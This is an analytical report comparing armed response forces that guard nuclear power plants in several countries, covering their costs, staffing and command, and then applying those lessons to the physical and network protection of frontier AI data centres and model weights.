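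On May 17, a drone started a fire in an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of Barakah, the Emirates' only nuclear power plant. Unit 3, one of four reactors, lost outside power and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). There were no casualties, and radiation levels remained normal.

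PBS's *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant* (2026) reported that the Emirati regulator said all units were "operating as normal". However, one reactor was on emergency power. Grossi told the IAEA's board in June that the drone had carried a "significant explosive payload" and called the incident a serious compromise of nuclear safety (IAEA, 2026). He described any attack on a nuclear facility as "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo". At the UN Security Council, he warned that a direct hit on Barakah could release a very large amount of radioactivity.

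Grossi praised the professional response of the staff on duty at Barakah, who kept the reactor safe after the drone got through.

Dalton (2026) reported in *Radiation Levels Normal After Barakah Nuclear Plant Drone Attack, Says IAEA* that the drone was one of three that entered the Emirates from the direction of the western border. Roxey and Sokolski wrote that it came from Iraq. If so, it had flown hundreds of kilometres, and patrols around the plant could not have found the people who launched it. Patrols might find someone flying a small drone from a nearby car park, which is one reason to treat short-range and long-range drones as separate problems.

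### What responders can do about each threat

| Threat | What a response force can do | Who has to do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Raiders | Stop them, if someone raises the alarm early and enough responders arrive in time | The operator, with barriers, sensors and alert guards |
| Insiders | Arrest them once somebody notices, and fight any armed people they let in | The operator and the state, with staff checks and rules against working alone |
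| Armies | Delay them briefly | The armed forces, away from the plant |
| Drones and missiles | Look for a pilot nearby, jam some small drones where the law allows, and guard against a second attack on foot | The state, with air defence, and the operator, with strong buildings and backup power |

States created these forces to stop raiders, and the Pelindaba attack was a more realistic test than the Greenpeace intrusions in France because the intruders were armed and willing to shoot. The guards at Pelindaba got no early warning and appear to have responded slowly, so the attack doesn't show that an on-site force is useless against raiders.

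Gerber suspected that someone in security helped the raiders at Pelindaba. If he was right, extra guards would have helped only if they were honest and could act without waiting for a dishonest colleague. Sending alarms to two separate teams would make it harder for one person to suppress them. An insider working alone is even harder for armed responders to stop, as the sabotage at Doel 4 in Belgium showed.

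During an air attack, the response force may need to stay in position. NTI warns that attackers could use drones to distract a plant's defenders, so if all the responders ran to a burning generator, they could leave the vital area open to attackers on foot. Firefighters and engineers should deal with the fire while the armed team guards potential targets.

### Where the operator's duty ends

An operator must be ready for the attackers described in its state's design basis threat. The state is responsible for defending against stronger attackers. This makes sense because a power company can't, and shouldn't be able to, buy fighter aircraft or decide to go to war.

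The boundary between attacks a plant must defend against and those left to the state is harder to apply in practice, and Roxey and Sokolski give the United States as an example. Since 1967, American regulations have excused reactor applicants from designing against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". Plants must defend against a trained ground team, vehicle bombs, insiders and cyber attacks, but not against drones, missiles or a foreign country's forces. The armed forces were expected to deal with those threats, but according to Roxey and Sokolski they were never assigned the job, and local police and state forces would respond first.

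The strike on Barakah shows another weakness in a rule based on who the enemy is. The Emirati government called it a terrorist attack, although it happened during a regional war. Nobody at the plant could have known, while the drone was in the air, whether a government or a militia had sent it, so a duty that depends on the answer is not much use to someone deciding whether to jam the signal.

It would be better to divide responsibility by weapon than by attacker. The state would handle tanks, missiles and large drones. The operator would be responsible for detecting small drones that anybody can buy, and the state would name in advance the police or soldiers with the legal power to jam them or shoot them down. The operator would remain responsible for keeping the reactor cool after any hit.

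Roxey and Sokolski want the United States to set a design basis threat for military attacks, starting with reactors on army bases and any plants it exports to the Middle East. They want designers to consider stronger or buried buildings, and plants that can stay safely shut down for days after losing everything on the surface. They accept that these measures could make some plants uneconomic, and argue that Congress should find out whether they would before construction begins.

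Grossi saw no need for a big overhaul of safety standards but expected a fresh look at the layout of external power lines, according to nuclear-news' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026). He said the Emirates had never imagined "in their wildest dreams" that someone would attack Barakah.

For existing plants, Grossi's approach is the better place to start. Attacks have cut off outside power at both Zaporizhzhia and Barakah. Better-separated power lines and more diesel fuel would help no matter who attacked, and would also help after a storm. They would not protect a reactor from a direct hit by a large missile. Designers can still address that risk in plants that haven't been built, so Roxey and Sokolski are right to want an answer before construction starts on new reactors in regions at risk of war.

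## How the forces compare in speed, cost and command

France, Belgium, the United Kingdom and Canada now all keep armed people at their nuclear power plants day and night. The four countries differ more in who pays, who commands and how many responders are on duty.

| | France | Belgium | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | National gendarmerie | Armed forces and Federal Police | CNC, a public police force | Plant operator |
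| Who pays | EDF | Electrabel in 2016 and 2017; not announced for the 2025 mission | Mostly the site operators | Plant operator |
| Source of legal authority | Gendarmes' powers as judicial police | Police powers for officers; general rules such as self-defence for soldiers | Energy Act 2004, which gives officers a constable's powers | CNSC sponsorship for weapons; provincial law for search and arrest in Ontario |
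| Position | On site | On site | On site | On site |
| Command in an attack | Prefect overall; the GIGN inside the plant once it arrives | Federal Police, with soldiers in support | CNC for its own officers; local police for the wider area | Operator's force at first, then as agreed with outside police |
| Testing | GIGN evaluations; a national exercise every 12 to 18 months | Little public information | Yearly exercises graded by ONR | Full exercise with outside police at least every two years |
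| Main known weakness | Few gendarmes on duty at some hours | Soldiers lack police powers and have other missions | Command and communications centre rated inadequate in March 2026 | Operator saves money by cutting posts |

French gendarmes and British nuclear police work for the state, but plant operators pay all or most of the cost.

Who employs the force matters more for legal authority. France and Britain post people who already have police powers. Canada had to use several laws to give company employees similar powers, and Belgium has yet to give its soldiers clear powers.

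In France, Belgium and Canada, the main weakness is the number of people available. The table lists no weaknesses in how well the responders fight, but governments would probably keep such weaknesses secret.

### How far is "on site"?

A force based on site can still be several minutes from the place it has to defend. Boisserie listed the area of each French site, from 35 hectares at Tricastin to 415 at Cattenom. If both sites were square, Tricastin would be about 600 metres across and Cattenom about 2 kilometres. A vehicle averaging 30 kilometres an hour would cross Tricastin in just over a minute and Cattenom in four.

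Cattenom is almost twelve times as large, but French platoons in 2014 varied only from about forty to fifty gendarmes. Comparing areas exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the gendarmes go to the vital points rather than covering every hectare. But if a large site's vital points are far apart, its commander may have to split the team between two bases, and each half would at first face the attackers alone.

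### Spain: gendarmes for a fixed fee

Spain's arrangement closely resembles the French one. A royal decree of December 2015 created response units of the Guardia Civil, a national police force with military status, and stationed them permanently inside nuclear power plants. According to CSN, the Spanish nuclear regulator, the units resulted from work on the country's design basis threat and its national response system. The interior ministry approved the threat description the same month.

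Operators pay a yearly fee for each officer. The Ministerio del Interior's *Orden INT/252/2021, de 16 de marzo* (2021) set it at 69,226.96 euros for a unit's first three years at a site and 48,743.89 euros after that. The fee falls by about 30 percent because it only has to cover upkeep once the unit is established.

In France, EDF repays what the gendarmerie spends, so EDF bears any increase in cost. Spain charges operators a fixed fee, so the state bears any increase until the interior ministry updates the fee, which requires favourable reports from the cabinet's economic committee and two other ministries. The fixed fee gives Spanish operators a predictable bill, but the Guardia Civil could come under pressure to economize if pay rose faster than the fee.

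Iberdrola's nuclear subsidiary challenged the decree before the Supreme Court, which agreed in January 2016 to hear the case, according to a notice in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2016). The challenge did not end the scheme, since the ministry was still updating the fee five years later.

Spain also has a public force on site that operators pay for, but it took a long time to build. In March 2021, more than five years after the decree, only one of the first five units had completed its deployment, and the other four had only recently begun theirs. Belgium had similar trouble staffing its police directorate, so a government that wants a specialized force can expect to need a temporary one for several years.

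### Sweden: armed guards who wait for the police

In 2010 the heads of Sweden's Forsmark, Oskarshamn and Ringhals nuclear plants wrote to the environment ministry to propose a rapid-reaction force large and well armed enough to match a group of saboteurs, according to The Local's *Nuclear plant heads propose armed security* (2010). The proposal would have required a change in the law. Two years later the radiation safety regulator, the national police and two other agencies also recommended armed guards, in a report described in The Local's *Swedish nuclear safety needs improving* (2012).

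In October 2012, Greenpeace activists climbed fences at two of the plants, 20 at Ringhals and 50 at Forsmark. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the regulator had concluded that security worked as intended. The plants detected the activists as they entered, and most were detained. The intrusions were good evidence that the alarms worked, but they did not test the response to an armed group. Guards at Oskarshamn had batons but no guns, according to The Local's *Armed guards to patrol Sweden’s nuclear sites* (2017).

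On February 4, 2016, Sweden's nuclear regulator ordered the country's plants to meet new licence conditions within a year. The conditions require armed guards and round-the-clock control of the perimeter with dogs, Nuclear Engineering International reported. A spokesman for Oskarshamn said there was no specific threat to any Swedish plant and pointed to terrorist attacks elsewhere, such as in Istanbul.

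In 2022 the Swedish regulator, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, still described the operators' task as delaying an attack and the police's as stopping it, so the plants' guards, though armed, were not a response force in the IAEA's sense. IAEA reviewers had raised the balance between the two roles in 2011. The regulator thought it had improved since then because the police had more resources, Sweden had a new counter-terrorism strategy, and the plants had strengthened their own protection.

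Separate rules apply to other Swedish nuclear sites, such as the central store for spent fuel. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (2008) requires guards at these sites to hinder and delay intruders, and to keep them out "if possible". The alarm station must have an attack alarm connected to the police, and the site must have at least two independent ways to speak to them.

Sweden therefore has armed guards on site but relies on police from outside as the decisive force. An armed guard can probably delay attackers longer than a guard with a baton, but the plan still fails if the police take too long. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the balance is right. The regulator may also have lacked enough information to judge, since the National Audit Office found that it inspected the plants' physical protection too rarely, according to a Swedish government communication to parliament.

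### How many people does one post take?

Keeping one post filled around the clock means covering 168 hours a week. If an officer is contracted for 40 hours a week but spends a fifth of that time on leave, ill or in training, 32 hours remain for the post, so each post needs 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 officers. A hypothetical site with ten posts would need about 53 officers, not counting managers or anyone on long-term leave.

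The result depends heavily on the 32 hours:

| Hours each officer gives at the post per week | People per post | People for ten posts |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4.7 | 47 |
| 32 | 5.25 | 53 |
| 28 | 6 | 60 |
| 24 | 7 | 70 |

More training therefore improves a force but leaves fewer officers available for posts, unless somebody pays for extra officers. If the site added eight hours of training a month, each officer would spend about 30 hours a week on post, and covering ten posts would take 56 officers. With only 53, one post would be empty about half the time. A manager could hide the shortage by cancelling the training, but the officers would then be less prepared for an attack.

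An average also doesn't show when the fewest officers are on duty. The same 53 officers could fill twelve posts by day and eight by night, and attackers who had watched the site would come at night. Regulators should therefore set a minimum number on duty for every hour, as Pompili proposed for France, as well as a total for the unit.

### What does each officer cost?

In 2013 EDF repaid 74.7 million euros for 882 gendarmes, or about 85,000 euros each. Pay and pension contributions made up about 65,000 euros of each gendarme's cost. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority employed just over 1,800 people in March 2026 and has a running budget of 194.5 million pounds for 2026/27, or nearly 108,000 pounds per employee.

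| Force | Year | Who is counted | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| French platoons | 2013 | Gendarmes only | About €85,000 |
| CNC | 2026/27 | Officers and civilian staff | About £108,000 |
| Spanish response units | 2021 | Officers, at the fee charged to operators | €69,227, falling to €48,744 |
| Canadian response forces | 2025 estimate | One member, with overhead | C$143,000 |

The figures in this table are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the British force is expensive or the Spanish one cheap. The French and British figures are thirteen years apart, and pay rose in that time. The British total also covers a headquarters, training centres, armed escorts at sea and protection for four non-nuclear energy sites. The French total excludes the GIGN and its helicopters, although the platoons depend on both.

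The cost per person also depends heavily on who is counted. Only about 1,400 of the CNC's people are police officers, and dividing the same budget among them gives 139,000 pounds each. Differences in housing, however, make the British force look less expensive relative to the French one. French operators help pay for the gendarmes' barracks through the 74.7 million euros, whereas the CNC's budget excludes the accommodation and utilities that British operators provide at nuclear sites.

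Pensions are harder to adjust for because governments differ in how much of the future cost they charge employers each year. The Spanish fee is also set by a ministry and may be higher or lower than an officer's actual cost.

Pay and pensions made up 76 percent of French costs in 2013, and staff costs are about 74 percent of the British authority's spending. A much cheaper force would therefore have to employ fewer people, because cheaper rifles or vehicles would save little.

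For the imaginary site, 53 officers would cost about 4.5 million euros a year at the French rate of 2013. At the Spanish rates of 2021, the operator would pay 3.7 million euros a year at first and 2.6 million after three years. A fairer comparison would use the cost of filling one armed post for a year, with the same items included and in the same year's prices. Governments could publish this figure without revealing how many posts any site has.

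### Where one force hands over to another

Several organizations would respond to a serious attack, and each handover between them takes time and can go wrong. The response starts with the guard in the alarm station, who has to tell the response force where to go. At Pelindaba in South Africa, the defence failed at this first step, before anyone had to decide who was in command.

The on-site force must work with local police. This is simplest in France, where both the on-site force and its reinforcements are gendarmes. The gendarmerie also has a middle layer, the interregional intervention platoons, which belong to the same counter-terrorist chain as the GIGN.

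Britain has a harder task because the CNC needs a working relationship with ten local police forces. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority's map shows CNC sites in the areas of one force in Scotland and nine in England. A good exercise in Kent does little to prepare officers in Suffolk. Canadian operators face the same difficulty with outside police.

The French rule that the GIGN takes command inside the plant on arrival prevents arguments about rank, but it does not define arrival. If the first helicopter lands with ten people who have never seen the building, the platoon commander may be better able to lead for another 15 minutes. It would be safer to transfer command only when the GIGN commander confirms by radio that they have the plans, know where everyone is and are ready to take over.

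Some decisions during an attack belong to the plant operator rather than the police. Suppose attackers are holding a pump building and the police commander wants the electricity cut so that officers can enter in the dark. The engineer running the reactor knows this would stop the pump. The commander is responsible for the assault and the operator for cooling the fuel, so they need to agree beforehand on which equipment nobody may switch off without the engineer's consent, and be able to reach each other within seconds.

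France prepares for a crisis partly by having gendarmerie and EDF staff meet beforehand. Boisserie reported that the gendarmerie places one liaison officer at EDF's headquarters and another in the company's nuclear production division. Each manager in one organisation has a named counterpart in the other, and the GIGN teaches the platoon commanders and their deputies tactical command and crisis management. These measures cost little compared with a platoon, and other countries could adopt them regardless of who employs their guards.

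### What joint exercises can reveal

Joint exercises are a good way to find practical failures, such as radios that don't connect the two forces, a locked gate that delays reinforcements, or arriving officers who can't tell plainclothes defenders from attackers.

In March 2026 CNC officers from Dungeness trained with Kent Police at the Channel Tunnel. According to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, the exercise successfully tested communications and the response to complex firearms scenarios in an unfamiliar place. It was useful practice for working together, but in an attack on Dungeness, Kent officers would be the ones in unfamiliar buildings, and CNC officers would have to guide them while under fire.

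Exercise organizers could test the handover by timing how long outside police take to get from the gate into position. Halfway through, they could separately ask the plant's shift manager, the on-site commander and the senior police officer who is in charge. If the answers differ, the plan needs work. Organizers could also remove the on-site commander as a simulated casualty to test whether a deputy could complete the handover.

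### Why nobody can rank the models by results

No public data show whether gendarmes, police, soldiers or company guards defeat attackers most often, because real attacks are too rare. By late 2014 the French platoons had faced no terrorist attacks or acts of sabotage. They may have deterred some attackers, but there would be no record of attacks that were never attempted.

Exercises are more common, but still far too rare to compare forces by how often they win. Suppose one country's force wins 90 percent of its exercises and another's wins 80 percent. By the usual statistical standards, each force would need about 200 exercises to give a good chance of detecting that difference. Canada requires one full exercise every two years at each of its 13 high-security sites, so it would need about 30 years to run that many. France holds one national exercise every 12 to 18 months and would need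 at least 200 years.

Exercise results also depend on how strong the mock attackers were, so a shared scenario would help comparison more than a longer record. Two friendly governments could send the same mock attacking team to a plant in each country and exchange the results confidentially. This wouldn't show which model was better in general, but each government would learn how its own force had lost.

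## What this means for guarding frontier AI compute

Companies train and run the most capable AI models in data centres. Some data centres have already been attacked, and governments may soon have to decide whether a few of them need armed protection like a nuclear plant's. A force a few minutes away would help against raiders trying to destroy the computers. It would do much less to prevent theft of the model, because a thief can copy it over a network and operators can encrypt the data on any hardware a thief might carry away.

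### What attackers could want

A trained model consists mostly of its *model weights*, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The American research institute RAND reported in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Yet the weights of a leading model at the time took up only terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives.

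Attackers might also want to steal the computers for their chips, or plant a device that gives them access later. A hostile government might want to destroy the site to hold back a rival's AI research.

| Aim | What attackers must do on site | When responders must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights over a network | Possibly nothing | Armed responders can't help |
| Steal servers or drives | Break in, remove the equipment and drive away | Before the thieves leave |
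| Plant a device | Reach one machine, perhaps for a minute | Before they reach it |
| Destroy the computers | Reach the computers, power supply or cooling, or strike from a distance | Before the damage |

### Attacks and breaches so far

Raiders have broken into data centres before. RAND cites a robbery in Chicago, reported in 2007, in which attackers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the site's fourth break-in in two years. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country, and they held resisting employees at gunpoint.

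In March 2026 drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next. By October, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) had also cited attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

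In the United States, the violence has so far mostly concerned plans to build data centres. Bloomberg Government reported that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed one. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings.

None of these attackers is known to have wanted an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, or arguably two.

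An AI company can also lose secrets without a raid. For example, an engineer could hide a recording device in a conference room, and an armed guard at the gate would let them in because they work there.

The recording could be valuable even if it revealed no model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques that improve AI systems.

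Outsiders may not need to come near the building, and guards at the door can't stop a remote attack. RAND cites hackers who got into the network of Target, an American retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

### What the security levels ask for

RAND's 2024 study proposes five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one below. It lists 38 ways to steal weights. Seven involve physical access, including an "armed break-in" and a "military takeover".

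| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre, with security guards |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guards, entry only for authorized people, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorists and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, with regular searches for intruders and hidden devices |
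| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | More guards and electronic surveillance, and a ban on devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Many more guards, supervision of everyone who enters, and rigorous inspection of devices |

RAND's summary of the levels doesn't specify how many guards a site needs or whether they should be armed. It covers only theft, so a site could meet every level and still be easy to blow up. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later published a proposal for a national "sprint" to reach SL5.

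The most detailed attempt so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, which works with AI companies and government specialists. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars, and it borrows the building rules for rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence. In the most sensitive areas, nobody could be alone and wireless devices would be banned. These areas would have entrances with two interlocking doors, and no windows unless safety codes required them.

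Someone would have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the secrets were accessible in the room, or within 15 if they were locked in approved containers. A working AI computer can't sit in a safe, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply. Few police forces could promise to respond that quickly at a site outside a town, so the operator would usually need responders on site.

But the draft's sections on buildings and physical protection don't mention an armed force. One unarmed guard who arrived in 4 minutes might meet the time limit but could not stop six people with rifles. The IAEA's definition of interruption requires enough trained and equipped responders to arrive, and the next draft should do the same.

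Many data centres start with much less physical protection than nuclear plants. Dunton (2025), in a report for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, wrote that physical protection often gets 5 percent or less of a data centre's construction budget, and that large companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1 percent. The association's members sell such protection and so benefit from higher spending, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

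### Copying the weights

The best defence against theft over a network is to slow the data down.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. An attacker could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than 18 days if special hardware limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second. The speeds are illustrative, but both RAND and the SL5 draft recommend such limits. Like a thick door, the limit delays the attacker after detection. The delay helps engineers, who can spot the traffic and disconnect the system, but not a response force, which has nobody to confront unless an insider at the site is helping.

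### Stealing the hardware

Thieves who want the computers have to break in, pull equipment out of the racks, load a vehicle and leave. If that takes 15 minutes after the alarm, police who need 25 minutes will arrive ten minutes after the thieves have gone. A theft of plutonium on that timeline would be a national emergency, while the seriousness of a server theft depends on whether the thieves can read the data on the machines.

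Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, a long secret number. Thieves who take encrypted drives but not the key get valuable hardware, but they can't use the model stored on it. The police still have to solve a serious burglary, but not within minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that chip theft is probably much easier to prevent than weight theft, and that current site security might be enough for chips if countries worked together.

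Encrypting the weights protects them only if the key is safe. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a running machine may hold the weights and the key in its memory. RAND describes attackers who freeze memory chips with liquid nitrogen to preserve a key long enough to read it. The SL5 draft therefore calls for chips that decrypt the weights only inside a tamper-protected processor. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such hardware takes years to develop and that the makers of current AI chips don't claim their chips are protected against physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes "secure weight modules", hardware that would protect the weights even where existing secure processors aren't good enough.

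Operators could also store the encryption key in a tamper-resistant module connected to the alarms. If someone forced the server room door, the module would delete the key and cut power to the machines, leaving any stolen drives unreadable. The owner could later restore the model from a protected copy elsewhere. Nuclear plants have no similar option, because their operators cannot make plutonium harmless when intruders get in.

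If an alarm erases keys, someone who only wanted to stop the computers could set it off on purpose, and a company that lost a day's work to a faulty sensor would be tempted to disconnect it. It would be safer to erase keys automatically only after two independent sensors detected someone inside the server room, so that a deer at the outer fence could not trigger it. A guard should still be able to erase them by hand earlier. The operator would also have to test the system regularly, because a module that fails to erase its key is hard to tell from a working one until a raid.

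Once encryption and erasure are reliable, an operator could depend on police half an hour away to deal with theft. Until then, a nearby armed team is a useful backup for the few sites that hold the most dangerous models.

### Planting a device

Someone planting a device wants the operator to think nothing happened. RAND mentions thieves who posed as overnight cleaners at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, and installed devices that recorded what staff typed. It also says a USB cable with a hidden chip for controlling a computer remotely costs as little as 180 dollars. Encryption alone doesn't stop this, because the device can stay in place until an authorized person unlocks the data.

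Armed responders will rarely hear about such an intrusion in time. Escorts, searches for devices and the rule against working alone are more useful, as they would have been at Doel 4.

This also changes what an operator should do after an ordinary break-in. If burglars spent five minutes among the servers before responders chased them away, the computers may no longer be secure, because the burglary could have been a cover for planting something. The operator should take every machine within the burglars' reach out of service until specialists have inspected it, even if little is missing.

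### Destroying the computers

Encryption doesn't protect against explosives or fire. Backups can save the weights, but the thousands of chips would still be lost. Attackers may not need to reach the chips if they can wreck the transformers or cooling equipment outside, which are often easier to approach.

An armed response force is most useful against this kind of attack. As at a reactor, it has to arrive before the damage is done. Neither the force nor the operator could do much against drones like those that hit Amazon's sites. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that data centres cannot move and that technology companies have no armies or air defences. Governments would have to supply the air defence, while companies could spread their computing over several sites so that one strike did less harm.

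Each backup of the model weights is another copy that could be stolen. RAND lists poorly protected extra copies among the ways thieves get in, and recommends keeping the weights in a few closely monitored places. Two or three well-guarded copies in different regions seem a better compromise than a single copy or many.

### Nuclear practices worth borrowing

Governments could begin by describing the attackers that an AI site must stop. Companies now largely decide this for themselves. The SL5 draft's billion-dollar adversary is helpful for designing networks, but the draft doesn't specify how many intruders to expect or what explosives they might carry. Governments know more about such threats and would need to share their description with designers before construction, as Canada's nuclear industry has asked its regulator to do.

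Matching protection to the consequences of an attack would also work for AI compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the American government how they protect their models and training, with stricter rules as the models become more capable. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends a single federal framework for data centre security. Ordinary data centres should not have to pay for protection designed for frontier models.

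Written agreements with local police cost little, and most large sites should have one. In *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, Goldenberg (2026) wants police chiefs and sheriffs involved in planning, with industry support for training. The agreement should specify who opens the doors, what police may switch off, and whom they should call at night.

Joint exercises would show whether the agreement works, and they matter more as these buildings become more secure. The SL5 draft calls for shielding that keeps radio signals from escaping, which would probably stop police radios from working inside. Interlocking doors meant to trap intruders could also trap the officers chasing them. Police could discover both problems in a short exercise, and the operator could then install wired telephones and an emergency release for the doors.

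### Where the comparison breaks down

Destroying a data centre might cause enormous financial losses and disruption to services, but it would release no radiation and so would not meet the IAEA's definition of sabotage. The danger from stolen weights is less direct, because it depends on what the model can do and what the thief does with it. A criminal could misuse the model within hours, or a foreign laboratory could study it quietly for years.

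Model weights can also become less dangerous over time. Plutonium stolen ten years from now would still be usable in a bomb, but a model that is exceptional today may be unremarkable by then. RAND notes that securing copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. A permanent garrison at one site is a poor fit because the most sensitive weights may have moved to a newer site by the time the force is fully trained.

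There is also no agreed threshold for which AI sites should have an armed force. Nuclear regulators can weigh the material, and 2 kilograms of plutonium puts a site in the strictest category. The SL5 draft applies to models that pass "capability thresholds", but each company would set its own and could set a high one to avoid the cost. Electricity use is easy to measure but misleading, because a small site can hold the weights of a model trained at a much larger site.

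A workable rule would separately assess whether the site holds readable weights of a model that the government considers dangerous and how much harm the loss of its computers would do. Protecting the weights would mainly call for encryption and control of insiders, while protecting the computers would call for barriers, spare capacity and sometimes armed responders.

### Extending a nuclear police force

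Britain is the obvious place to try this. It changed the law in 2023 to let the CNC guard more than nuclear sites. The UK Government's *Energy Security Bill factsheet* gave protecting essential services and critical national infrastructure as a reason for the change. Data centres have counted as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament (Clark, 2026).

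That status does not bring armed guards. When the government announced it, it promised a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the security services and a coordinated response to emergencies, according to Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024). The four non-nuclear sites the CNC took on in 2025 are all energy facilities. The force wants to become the leading organization for the armed protection of national infrastructure, but there appears to be no public plan for it to guard data centres.

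The main obstacle would be finding enough officers. The government wants 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, according to HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). Twelve 500-megawatt sites would provide that, and keeping ten armed posts filled at each would take about 630 officers, nearly half as many as the CNC has now. The CNC could guard one or two exceptional sites much sooner.

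### Posting officers at the company's expense

France and Spain station gendarmes at nuclear plants and charge the operators for them, and a government could offer an AI company similar terms. India comes closest to doing this for data centres through its Central Industrial Security Force (CISF), a home ministry force that protects sensitive government and private installations.

At Manesar, near Delhi, the CISF assigned 159 people to guard the data centre of the national identity system around the clock, with commandos in vehicles as a quick reaction team, according to GConnect's *CISF to guard UIDAI data centre at Manesar*. That is enough to staff about 30 posts at all times. The CISF also protects the Delhi headquarters of India's national intelligence database, ThePrint reported. Both sites hold government records rather than frontier AI models, but they show that a state can consider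 a data centre worth guarding with an armed force. The CISF also works at private sites, so India could probably protect a private AI company's data centre in the same way.

This route gives a site people with clear legal powers, and the company that creates the need can pay for them. The contract should set a minimum number on duty and let either side end it after a notice period, since AI sites may lose their importance faster than power plants.

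### Lending soldiers in a crisis

Soldiers are the quickest option, as Belgium showed in 2016, and the only one of the three that could bring air defences. A government that expected an attack on a particular data centre could send them within days. But Belgium's soldiers lacked police powers, and their temporary mission went on for years. A government that might need soldiers should write their powers into law beforehand, with an end date that only parliament can extend. It should also have them visit the data centre, which is as confusing to a newcomer as a reactor.

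### Are armed forces worth it?

The case for an armed response force is strongest at the few sites that hold the most capable models or a large share of a country's computing power. States may want to steal or destroy what these sites hold, local police may be far away, and chips with built-in protection are still some years off. A visible armed force could also deter amateurs who would otherwise attack the staff.

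An armed force would add little to the cost of a large data centre. At the CNC's current cost per employee, the 53 people needed to fill ten posts would cost about 5.7 million pounds a year. A planned campus at Blyth in northern England will cost 10 billion pounds, so the force would add about 0.06 percent of that each year. The expense would be a heavy burden for a small data centre, which has much less need for such a force. Even a rich company should first ask whether the money would do more good spent on better encryption or staff checks, since only two of the 38 attack methods on RAND's list involve armed intruders.

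Escalation is a more serious problem. Many people near proposed data centres are angry about them, and some will climb fences. Armed officers would then have to distinguish protesters from terrorists, as French gendarmes do, but with less at stake, because damage to a data centre's cooling unit will not cause a radiation leak. Unarmed guards should handle protests, and armed officers should stay close to the equipment they protect. Soldiers and air defences could also make a private site look more like a military one to an enemy, so a government should not station them there merely to signal how important AI is.

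The hardest objection is that guards could give the state power over AI companies, since officers who protect the doors could also keep the company's own staff out or let government agents in. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. In Myanmar, the state's own armed soldiers entered the data centres.

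Keeping state officers away would not remove this danger, since a government determined to seize a data centre can send police from elsewhere. Guards employed by the company, as at Canadian nuclear plants, would be more loyal to it, but a private company would then have an armed force protecting a technology that the public may want to control. If a state does post officers, they should guard the outside of the building and have no access to keys or weights. The law should require a court order before they help anyone take over the computers, and the company should be able to call an independent judge at any hour.
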